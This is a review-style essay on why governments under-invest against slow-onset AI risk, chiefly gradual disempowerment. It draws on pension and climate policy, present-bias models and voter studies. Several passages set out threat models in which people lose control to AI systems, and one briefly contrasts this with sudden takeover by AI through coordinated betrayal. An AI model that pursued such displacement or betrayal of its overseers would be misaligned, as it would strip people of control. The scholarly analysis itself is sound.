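# Political short-termism and the conditions for long-term policy investment against slow-onset AI risk

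## Policy investment and the gradual loss of human influence

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to favour policies that bring benefits soon over policies that would bring larger benefits later. Scholars have studied it mostly in fields such as pensions, infrastructure and climate change. In the mid-2020s some AI researchers began to warn that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over work and decisions that have always needed people. This danger would test governments in a similar way, because preventing it would require higher taxes or slower adoption of useful technology now, while most of the benefit would come years later.

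Slow-onset AI risk is harm from AI that accumulates over years through many small changes, with no single triggering event. Its best-known form is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) introduced the term in January 2025. A leading machine-learning conference published a version that July, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026.

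### Paying now, passing the bill on, or waiting

Harold Lasswell defined politics as who gets what, when and how. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, complained that students of public policy had examined every part of that definition except "when". He calls the missing subject policy investment, meaning a policy that imposes burdens on society now in order to bring larger benefits later. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, pointed out that this includes not only public spending but also regulation that changes what people and firms do today for the sake of long-term results.

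In a hypothetical country, economists expect AI to start pushing down office workers' wages in twenty years, costing them 18 billion crowns in total. The government could levy 1 billion a year from office workers' pay for ten years and deposit the money in a public fund at the end of each year. If the fund earns 4 per cent a year above inflation, it will hold about 12 billion when the levy stops and about 17.8 billion ten years later, when wages begin to fall. Office workers will have paid in 10 billion and will get back nearly all of what they lose.

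If the government does nothing, nobody pays for twenty years and office workers then lose 18 billion. They could avoid both the levy and the loss if their union persuaded parliament to pass a law today that compensates them from year 21 by cutting pensions. Pensioners would then lose the 18 billion instead. Jacobs calls this delayed redistribution, which means arranging for another group to bear a future problem without paying to reduce it.

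| Choice | Office workers pay, years 1–10 | Office workers lose, from year 21 | Pensioners lose, from year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 18 billion | 0 |
| Delayed redistribution | 0 | 0 | 18 billion |
| Policy investment | 10 billion | 0.2 billion | 0 |

This arithmetic makes the levy look slightly better than it is. Jacobs adds that a policy investment must return more than the payers' discount rate (the rate at which they mark down delayed benefits) and more than other available uses of the same money. Office workers who could earn 4 per cent in a savings account gain nothing from a public fund that earns 4 per cent, unless the fund does something that private saving cannot, such as pooling the risk among people who do not know which of them will lose most. A levy that paid for measures to limit the fall in wages would have a stronger claim to be called a policy investment.

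Governments have made both kinds of choice. In 1977 the United States faced rising pension costs and enacted what was then its largest single peacetime tax increase. The increase cost contributors more than 0.4 per cent of national income a year over the first four years, and officials expected it to let them hold benefits steady until 2029 without raising contributions again. Britain made the opposite choice in 1986, when Margaret Thatcher's government cut the earnings-related state pension for people who would retire later. The cuts reached full force only in 2010, and they moved most of a future bill from taxpayers and employers to pensioners. Most scholars had rated the British reform as more radical because it cut benefits more deeply. Jacobs argues that the American politicians did the harder thing by making their own constituents pay early.

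Elected governments can look past the next election and make long-term policy investments. Ogami (2024) reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* and similarly concluded that short-termism is strong under some conditions and weak under others.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes something similar to the invented levy for AI, a tax on tokens, which are the small units of text that companies use to measure their language models' work. The paper urges legislatures to act before governments come to depend on AI revenue and lose their reason to look after citizens.

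### Six claims about losing influence

That last worry comes from Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument runs through six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures at present produce outcomes that people broadly want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the plain fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
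3. If AI replaces the labour and thought, both protections weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one of them can deepen the loss in the others.
6. If the drift continues across all of them, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe if it becomes effectively irreversible.

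The argument depends mostly on the difference between explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, as when voters remove a government or customers stop buying from a firm. Implicit control needs no such decision. A tax office needs clerks and an army needs soldiers, and both can resign, strike, leak documents or stall over an order they find outrageous. A state funded by income tax also has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work. Nobody designed these protections, and they are easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without them.

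The two kinds of control are also linked. Shoppers can reward one firm and punish another only if they have money to spend, which for most people comes from wages. Automation can therefore weaken an explicit form of control without changing anyone's legal right to use it. It is disputed whether voting power would hold up better than purchasing power.

Kulveit and colleagues use the claim that systems affect one another to answer the objection that people would see what was happening and stop it through politics. If voters ask the state to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend part of that profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. If they win, they have more to spend next time. A firm that refuses on principle to replace its human staff may also lose customers to a cheaper rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressure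 to lose out, in time, to those who do not.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that people working with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before any fully autonomous AI does. If the work they produce with AI fits human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could start to drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs, so employment figures would not show the change.

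How bad the end state would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems, even if their living standards rise. National income might grow fast while people decide very little about what the economy produces. Machines might produce most songs, news and conversation, and a government might deliver excellent services that no election could change. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need. They would have trouble paying for food or housing in a very rich world because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and the state would no longer have a reason to respect its citizens' basic interests.

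Relative disempowerment is the harder case for a politician to campaign on because voters would experience it as prosperity. It could also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, a policy that preserves such a means has value even if it does nothing to slow the loss of influence.

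Critics dispute several steps of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, disputes the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption.

### No villain and no decisive moment

Discussion of AI risk has long focused mainly on two other kinds of disaster. In a sudden takeover, AI systems outmanoeuvre people after a jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal. In misuse, a person or group uses AI to harm others, for example by building a weapon or seizing power. Both involve an agent with a harmful aim and an act that somebody could in principle detect and block.

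Gradual disempowerment can happen without dangerous AI or malicious users. A hospital that automates its scheduling is acting sensibly, and so is a ministry that uses software to screen applications. The AI can follow instructions and pass every test a safety team would run, and it still does a job that a person used to do. Checking models for dangerous abilities, or keeping them away from criminals, would barely affect this process.

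The earlier *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions (disinformation, insecure systems, economic shocks) wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event brings about collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path that could reach its end without a triggering event, a difference that matters greatly for politics.

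### Why slow onset makes action harder

A single event can push governments to act on a threat they have long neglected. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) study "creeping crises", threats that build up over a long period, show themselves in scattered incidents and get too little response from the authorities. One of their cases is AIDS in the United States. Many people had died and politicians had said almost nothing about the disease when it killed the film star Rock Hudson in 1985. The Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after his death, which had increased public attention but not the medical danger. It is hard to think of an equivalent event for a slow loss of human influence, since no one dies of it and it happens to everybody at once.

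Boin and colleagues also warn that when officials deal competently with a symptom, attention fades while the underlying threat keeps growing. A decent retraining scheme after a wave of office redundancies might have this effect. A slow threat does give the authorities time that a fast one would not, but this helps only if they know they need it.

Slowing the process is also politically difficult because the gains come before the losses. A firm that replaces a department with AI sees the saving in its next accounts, customers may see lower prices, and the treasury may collect more tax from higher profits. Any loss of influence comes later and falls on no one in particular. A minister who proposes to slow the process would have to take visible gains away from people to protect them from a loss they have not felt.

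A gradual loss of human influence would be hard to detect, even for people looking for it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why accumulating harms draw less attention than vivid catastrophes. Slow harms offer no striking moment to report. Their causes are hard to separate, since someone who grows isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already isolated. They are also hard to measure, because an investigator must first choose a starting point, a period and an outcome. This is a position paper mainly about individual users, and it gives reasons to expect neglect without measuring its extent. Still, the reasons apply fairly well to institutions. If a parliament has less influence in 2035 than it did in 2025, AI will be one of many possible causes.

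Pension reformers in Washington could point to a projected year in which the money would run out, but nobody can name the year in which human influence over the economy will fall below some safe level, because there is no agreed way to measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as conceptual shorthand, and treats deciding which forms of influence matter as partly a value judgement. Without a projected date, waiting another year will look reasonable every year.

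### From pensions and climate to AI

Two theories deal with governments in this position. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) argued that elected governments make policy investments when they have enough protection from punishment at the polls (electoral safety), when decision makers believe the benefits will come (expected long-term returns), and when institutions stop powerful groups from shifting the burden onto others (institutional capacity). In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) called problems "super wicked" when time is running out, the people trying to solve them also cause them, central authority is weak or missing, and policies discount the future irrationally, giving later harm less weight than people's own considered interests would justify.

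Jacobs tested his theory on pensions, and Levin and colleagues built theirs around climate change, so applying either to slow-onset AI risk is an inference. In the workshop paper *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to link short-sighted policy to disempowerment more directly, arguing that the habit of chasing visible crises itself pushes people out of decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, the human capacity to govern decays past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures come from the model's own equations, so they illustrate how such a process might run rather than forecast it.

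It is still unclear whether governments are discounting slow-onset AI risk, by what mechanism, and what could change that. The right remedy depends on the mechanism. Better forecasts will not help if a government already believes the danger is real but expects to lose office over the cost of preventing it. Ministers with a safe parliamentary majority still won't impose a levy if they think the money would be wasted.

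## Why super wicked problem theory predicts delay

Super wicked problem theory traces delay to how governments weigh immediate costs against later harm. It builds on the work of the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 called a social problem "wicked" if, among other things, nobody can define it neatly, test a solution immediately or say when the work is finished. Levin and colleagues thought this described most policy problems and wanted a narrower category for climate change. They first called climate change "super wicked" in 2007, and by 2012 they had worked out the category's four features in detail.

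### The four features

In a super wicked problem, time is running out. Supporters of universal health care in the United States lost in 1993 and tried again under President Obama, with a different result. Climate campaigners cannot count on a second attempt, because warming continues whatever legislators agree on.

The people who want to solve a super wicked problem also cause it. When Levin and colleagues wrote about climate change, homes produced roughly 17 per cent of American carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles 20 per cent, so a voter who favoured cutting emissions probably also added to them by driving a car and heating a home.

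Central authority is weak or missing. No institution can order every country to cut emissions, and even within one country, many ministries, industries and local governments make the decisions that matter.

Finally, policies discount the future irrationally. The public and decision makers have strong evidence of serious harm but still choose as if only the next few years mattered.

Levin and colleagues say that this discounting results partly from the other three features, but they do not explain each link. Two are easy to infer. People who support a policy may lose their enthusiasm when they have to pay for it. And without a central authority, nobody can hold a government to a promise it made ten years ago or assure it that other governments will keep theirs. The third feature, that time is running out, is harder to link to discounting because it should make people act sooner. It matters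 mainly because it can turn an ordinary delay into a permanent loss.

### The smoker's promise

Levin and colleagues compare governments to smokers. A smoker knows that her habit is likely to damage her health, though not exactly how or when, and smokes anyway for the immediate pleasure. She cares a great deal whether she has a cigarette today or tomorrow, but hardly at all whether she has one in a year or in a year and a day. She can therefore sincerely decide to quit next month and then fail to do so. If she understands this about herself, she can pay a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday.

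Governments do something similar when they announce a target that requires little of them at first. They may believe that acting will be cheaper later, once technology has improved. As the date approaches, the immediate costs become prominent again and they postpone action. At the Durban climate talks in December 2011, countries agreed to work towards a legal framework that might not take effect until 2020, after the date by which scientists said emissions had to peak.

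Economists describe this pattern with a short formula for present bias, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997:

U = u(0) + β Σ δ^t u(t), for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

U is the value someone puts on a plan today, u(0) is what the plan brings today, and u(t) is what it brings t years from now. The factor δ (delta) is usually a little below 1 and shrinks costs and benefits slightly more with each year of delay. β (beta) shrinks everything after today by the same proportion. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias. With a β of 0.6, anything in the future loses 40 per cent of its weight, on top of the yearly discount.

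Suppose a government can carry out a reform that costs 10 in the year it acts and, eight years later, brings a benefit of 14. The government's β is 0.6 and its δ is 0.99.

- Acting today: −10 + 0.6 × 0.99^8 × 14 = about −2.2
- Acting next year: 0.6 × (−0.99 × 10 + 0.99^9 × 14) = about +1.7

Never acting scores 0, so the government plans to act next year. When next year arrives, the cost again falls in the present, acting again scores −2.2, and the government postpones the reform by another year. This repeats every year, so the reform never happens. With a β of 1, acting today would score about +2.9, and the government would act immediately.

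A deadline might not help. With these discount factors, a benefit between about 10.8 and 18.1 justifies the cost by the government's own unbiased calculation, but the government's bias always makes acting today look worse than never acting, even in the last year when action is possible. If the benefit is above 18.1, acting today looks better than never acting, but waiting a year looks better still unless the benefit is enormous. A government that kept waiting for this reason would act in the final year, provided it knew which year that was.

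The endless planning also depends on the government's mistaken belief that it will act later. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their self-control problems, from sophisticated people, who do. Naive people put off tasks whose burdens come before their benefits, and sophisticated people do so less. In the example, a sophisticated government would still not act today, because acting still scores −2.2. But it would stop believing its own promise to act later, and so would have a reason to look for a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder for a later government to abandon a decision.

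### Other reasons for leaving a reform undone

A government may have reasons other than present bias for not carrying out the reform. It may care less about later years at a steady rate, which economists call pure time preference. It may doubt that the benefit will arrive. It may expect people to be richer in eight years, so that the same benefit will mean less to them. Or it may be patient and confident but face a collective action problem, because it would pay the whole cost of a reform that mostly benefits other countries.

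The table shows scores for the same reform under five governments. Each government has β = 1 and δ = 0.99 unless the table gives another value.

| Reason for not acting | Assumption | Acting today | Acting next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | β = 0.6 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Pure time preference | δ = 0.95 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Uncertainty | The benefit has a 70 per cent chance of arriving | −1.0 | −0.9 |
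| Growth | Incomes rise by 4 per cent a year, and each unit counts for less in proportion | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Collective action | Ten countries share the benefit equally and one pays | −8.7 | −8.6 |

Only the present-biased government wants the reform next year. The other four don't want it this year or next, so they would promise it only to please somebody. A sincere promise that a government later abandons is therefore a sign of present bias, though not proof, since governments also change their minds when they learn something new.

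The remedies differ too. If all ten countries in the last row carried out the reform together, each would score +2.9, so they need an enforceable treaty. More patience would not help them. The doubtful government needs better evidence, or it may be right to hold back.

The argument from growth works for losses of money but does not fit gradual disempowerment well. Richer people would not obviously mind relative disempowerment less, and absolute disempowerment would leave most people poorer, so by the same argument their losses would count for more.

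Levin and colleagues call a climate policy irrational if it does not match what the scientific evidence requires, and they observe that almost every country's policy fails this test. They deliberately set aside whether individuals discount consistently, so the term does not imply that anyone has a low β. Every government in the table could end up with an irrational policy in this sense, so their diagnosis leaves the mechanism open. It also depends on scientists having established fairly clearly what needs to happen and by when.

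### Whether a government can have a β

*A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2011) shows that a government can procrastinate like the smoker even though it has no cravings and its members change, and even if each minister is as patient as the average citizen.

In their model, two parties compete for office and discount the future exactly as citizens do. Each party gives full weight to the country's gains and losses while it governs and less weight while it is in opposition. One reason is that citizens who are doing well tolerate more public spending, which gives the governing party more money for its own projects. Because the governing party cannot be sure of holding office in any later term, it further discounts all costs and benefits that come after the current one.

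If incumbents have no advantage in elections, the size of this markdown is easy to calculate:

β = θ + (1 − θ) × p

Here p is the party's chance of governing in any later term, and θ (theta) is the weight it gives to the country's welfare while in opposition. If p is 0.5 and θ is 0.2, β is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, as in the earlier example. With four-year terms, the reform again scores −2.2 if the party acts now and +1.7 if the winner of the next election has to carry it out.

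This result requires both that a party might lose office and that it would care less in opposition than in office. If either condition failed, β would be 1. In the example, acting now is better for the party than never acting if its chance of governing in each later term exceeds 72 per cent. Furusawa and Lai therefore predict that dominant parties procrastinate less, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test. Their examples of dominant parties are the Liberal Democratic Party in post-war Japan and the People's Action Party in Singapore.

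Their model also allows less bleak outcomes than the example of a reform that never happens. When the benefit is large compared with the cost, the parties act immediately. When the benefit is more moderate, they may act after a delay or in stages, with each party carrying out part of the remaining reform when its turn comes. A merely impatient government would carry out the whole reform at once or not at all, and would never want a successor to do it.

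Other economists have reached similar conclusions about turnover. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, argues that politicians who fear losing power have inconsistent preferences over time and may subsidise green technology so that later politicians find it worthwhile to act sustainably. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, model policymakers who want sustainable policies in the future but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. In this model, more countries join an environmental treaty than would if their governments were consistent, because the treaty helps a government to bind itself. This effect is stronger where politics is unstable and polarised. In *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, Bergmann and Moretti ask which deficit rules would suit a present-biased government.

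These models are theoretical, so they show that patient politicians could produce the smoker's pattern, but not how often they do. Furusawa and Lai also assume that a party's policy has no effect on its chances of re-election. A minister who expects a new tax to lose votes has a further reason to leave it to somebody else.

### How well the features fit gradual disempowerment

Gruetzemacher described AI problems as super wicked well before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment by that name. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) applied the four features to military AI, job losses from automation and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Gruetzemacher saw these problems as entangled. Mass unemployment, for example, might lead voters to elect populists who abandoned earlier agreements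 on AI safety. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) compared AGI with Rittel and Webber's ten older features and concluded that it was a wicked problem too. Doker stated that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI.

Job loss is only one way people might lose influence, so applying the four features to gradual disempowerment as a whole is an inference.

The claim that people who want to solve the problem also cause it fits AI risk well. An office worker who is worried about AI may use a chatbot to write to her member of parliament about it. Gruetzemacher points out that some of the money people spend on AI products helps companies develop and sell more of them. The comparison with climate change is not perfect, because a few AI developers gain far more than their users do, so part of the conflict is an ordinary one between groups with different interests.

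The closing window only partly fits AI risk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose influence also lose the means of getting it back. If they are right, delay is in one respect more damaging than in climate policy, because a public that fails to act on AI may have less power at its next attempt, whereas a warmer atmosphere does not in itself weaken anybody's vote. But climate scientists can estimate when warming will pass a given limit. Auld, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*, cited a better than even chance that the world would reach 1.5 °C of warming between 2021 and 2040. Gruetzemacher had only a survey in which most experts expected AGI within 100 years and an estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within two decades. Neither figure shows when a loss of influence would become irreversible, so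 a government that would act only in the last possible year could easily miss it.

AI risk also only partly fits the criterion of weak central authority. In 2018 Gruetzemacher found no intergovernmental body devoted to safe AGI or to the effects of mass job automation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as spreading through the United States and much of the world "with very few tailored governance mechanisms". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats AI as a collective action problem and recommends polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority share the work, an approach associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

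Yet a national government has more control over gradual disempowerment than over the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, but a country's own laws largely determine whether a person or a program decides its citizens' benefit claims. The main limit on a government may be its fear that local firms will fall behind competitors in countries that automate faster. Gruetzemacher thought the incentives were worse than for climate change, where everybody benefits from cooperation, because some may do better by refusing to cooperate on AI.

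Irrational discounting fits slow-onset AI risk poorly, at least so far. Levin and colleagues had in mind governments that disregarded overwhelming evidence. The case for worrying about gradual disempowerment rests mostly on disputed arguments, and there is no equivalent of the 1.5 °C limit to measure policies against, so a government that does nothing may just be uncertain. Gruetzemacher thought people were unlikely to delay improvements in their quality of life for longer-term benefits. That sounds plausible, but accepting a definite gain despite a disputed risk is not always irrational. AI laws that governments pass and then postpone would be better evidence of irrational discounting, if they were postponed because the costs were approaching.

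### What the label explains

Critics doubt that calling a problem wicked helps explain why it is hard. Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, complain that Rittel and Webber's list of attributes is so vague that every social problem is wicked on one reading and almost none is on another. They also think the list reflects an outdated pessimism about social science, and cite the field experiments on poverty that won Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee a Nobel prize in 2019. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) rejects the concept and attributes the difficulty to the political distance between the people trying to deal with a problem. The policy experts surveyed for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* saw few problems, if any, that had all the attributes on the list. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) raises a similar doubt about AI, noting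 that some solutions would be testable if found, whereas solutions to wicked problems are supposed to be untestable.

Auld and colleagues, the same four scholars as Levin and colleagues, reply that their four features pick out a much narrower set of problems. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but a circularity remains. Irrational discounting is one of the four features, so the label "super wicked" cannot also explain why governments discount. Any explanation has to come from the other three. The scholars also meant the features to guide the design of lasting policies, and the features could be useful for that even if they explain little.

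COVID-19 suggests that the other three features are not enough to produce a long delay. Many governments closed schools and borders within weeks, at enormous cost, even though Auld and colleagues find all four features in the pandemic and note that some politicians in Italy and the United States at first resisted advice to lock down. They describe commitments as strong in the pandemic and weak on climate change, and point out that a pandemic's immediate and widespread effects focus attention in a way that climate change often does not. Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change in this respect, and its lack of a visible emergency is a better reason to expect delay than the super wicked label.

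## How elections reward visible relief over prevention

Voters can see a government respond to an emergency but rarely see it prevent one, so a government that prevents a slow harm may lose votes over the cost and get no credit for the result. Jacobs calls protection from that punishment "electoral safety". A party that expects to win comfortably can risk losing some votes over a new levy, while a party in a close race could lose office.

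### Voters who judge by the past

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus modelled a government that chooses between unemployment and inflation. Lower unemployment pleases voters immediately but raises inflation, both now and later. Voters in the model reward or punish a government for conditions they have already experienced. Nordhaus (1989) restated the model's two main predictions. The first is that governments fight inflation early in their terms and stimulate the economy as elections approach. The second is that, because voters look backwards, the political system has a short time horizon and ends up with high inflation.

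The same reasoning counts against almost any policy investment. In the example of the levy on office workers, payments begin in year 1 and benefits in year 21. With elections every four years, five elections would pass before anyone benefited, and the governments that collected the levy would have its cost on their record but no benefit.

Economists and political scientists have disputed Nordhaus's view of voters. Later tests in industrial democracies found little sign of the predicted cycle in output and unemployment, though inflation tended to rise just after elections. *A New View of Political Accountability for Economic Performance* (1985) compared naive voters with voters who correctly foresee the consequences of current policies. Both assumptions explained support for American presidents equally well, so the comparison did not show which was right.

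A bigger difficulty is that the model gives every elected government the same reason to refuse long-term investments, so it cannot explain why some make them. American politicians in 1977 and British ministers in 1986 both answered to voters who could punish them, yet only the Americans made contributors pay early for future pensions. Nordhaus's model does predict unpopular measures soon after an election, which fits the date of the American tax increase. But governments in the model adopt those measures early so that they can be generous before the next election, whereas the Americans expected the benefits of their tax increase to come over half a century.

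Evidence on election timing is also mixed. In the studies Ogami reviewed, democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years, and renewable energy spread more slowly in rich countries in those years. But election years made no clear difference to rich countries' carbon emissions, and Canadian local politicians were no less willing to invest in infrastructure when an election was near. Members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental policies before an election, including members who had received large donations from the oil and gas industry.

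### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Natural disasters allow a more direct test of what voters reward, because governments can spend both before and after them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and training for firefighters. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

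Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person over three years raised the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of around $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

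Voters were ignoring a very good return on preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising this spending by 1 per cent over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next term, or $7.37 for every dollar. Flood defences keep working after that, and Healy and Malhotra put the total return at about $15 per dollar, discounting later savings by 4 per cent a year and assuming that the defences lost 6 per cent of their value each year. This figure is an average for projects that were carried out. If the government chose the most urgent ones first, the next project would return less.

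Short memories alone do not explain Healy and Malhotra's results, although they called voters myopic. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the reason. They also did not reward especially large projects. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments.

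By analogy, a government that sent cheques to office workers after a wave of AI redundancies could expect some gratitude from voters. It could expect much less for keeping enough trained clerks to run the tax office without AI, because that would protect everyone a little without sending anyone money.

Some voters may not know how well prevention works. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel that found opposition to preparedness spending came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters. If so, telling voters about the $15 return might win some of them over, but a minister who wants to prevent a gradual loss of human influence has no such figure to offer.

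### How long voters remember

Growth in the election year influences American presidential elections far more than growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2014) found in *Substituting the End for the Whole* that voters do not intend this. Survey respondents said they weighed all four years of a president's term roughly equally, with only slightly more weight on recent years. In experiments, participants rated an unnamed president after seeing graphs of the economy in each year of the term, and they relied heavily on the final year. This bias disappeared when the researchers also showed them total growth over the term.

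*Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) attributes this focus to the way governments and the media present statistics. Voters want to know about total growth, but the news mostly covers recent growth, and they unknowingly use that instead. Research described by LSE (2016) suggests instead that voters judge a government's entire record.

Better statistics would help a president whose good years came early in the term. They would do less for policy investments, because a voter who weighed all four years equally would still not count a benefit that arrives in year 21.

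Gratitude can outlast a single term, however. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded large parts of eastern Germany, about a month before a federal election that many expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent about 45,000 soldiers, paid €500 to each person affected and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Schröder's coalition kept its majority by only a few seats. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) compared how votes changed in flooded and unflooded districts, and estimated that the government's response gained the Social Democrats about 7 percentage points in the flooded districts in 2002. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

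Some voters, then, remember a benefit for at least three years. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their estimate as an upper bound, since the aid was unusually generous, easy to credit to the government and fresh in people's minds on election day. The Social Democrats earned lasting credit for compensating flood victims, but that does not mean they would have earned any for building higher dykes in 1999.

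### Impatience or distrust

Voters who ignore past prevention may still support proposals for future prevention. In one American experiment that Ogami reviewed, people were less short-sighted when judging a policy's future consequences than its past ones. People who oppose a long-term policy may dislike waiting for its benefits or doubt that the benefits will arrive.

In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tried to separate these reasons by surveying 1,067 American adults. They described a reform of Social Security, the American state pension scheme, that would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly varied whether respondents were told that, without the reform, the scheme would run into trouble in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower when the trouble was 40 years away than when it was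 5 years away. This was a moderate effect, roughly the same size as the difference made by having a college degree.

The effect depended on trust. People who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for earlier benefits, while people with little trust were highly sensitive to delay. Jacobs and Matthews concluded in *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012) that most of the bias towards the present came from uncertainty about whether policies would work and whether politicians would keep their commitments, and they found little evidence of impatience. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they added that delay mattered much less to respondents who had read that the reform would be easy to carry out.

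A voter who distrusts politicians can look exactly like an impatient one. Suppose a reform costs a voter 1 now and promises her 2 later. She cares as much about the future as about today, but she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each year that politicians will spend the money on something else.

- Benefit after 5 years: 2 × 0.97^5 = about 1.72
- Benefit after 40 years: 2 × 0.97^40 = about 0.59

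She supports the first reform and opposes the second, although she is perfectly patient. If she put the yearly risk at 0.5 per cent, the promises would be worth about 1.95 and 1.64, and she would support both.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers could assign delays at random but not people's trust in government, and trusting people may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. In the 2008 paper, telling respondents that experts expected the plan to work raised their confidence in it by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of those who read that trouble was 40 years away still put it at 20 years or less, so the survey may have understated how much a 40-year delay matters.

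Not all later studies find that distrust is the main obstacle. Ogami describes a conjoint experiment in Finland, in which people chose between policies with randomly varied features. Participants accepted policies with benefits in 5 to 10 years, but support dropped significantly when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away. Their trust in parliament, politicians and parties made no difference to this. In other surveys that Ogami reviewed, most British respondents gave future generations at least as much weight as their own, while most German respondents wanted their government to put present needs first.

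Part of the disagreement may arise because patience is hard to measure. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that the usual questions mix up dislike of waiting with dislike of risk. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill report a broad consensus that impatience among voters, politicians and other decision makers is a significant source of political short-termism. The American experiments give only weak support to the claim about voters. The evidence for distrust is strongest in the United States and for pensions, so it may not apply everywhere or to a danger as unfamiliar as gradual disempowerment.

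Whether voters are impatient or distrustful matters because the two problems need different remedies. Guarantees about the distant future will not do much to persuade impatient voters, so a government has to bring some benefits forward or make the costs less noticeable. Such guarantees may be what distrustful voters need. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) argue that support for public investment depends on whether institutions make its promised benefits credible. In their follow-up experiments, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for those purposes. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project. Jacobs and Matthews infer that much American opposition to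 taxes comes from mistrust of particular institutions rather than hostility to government action in general.

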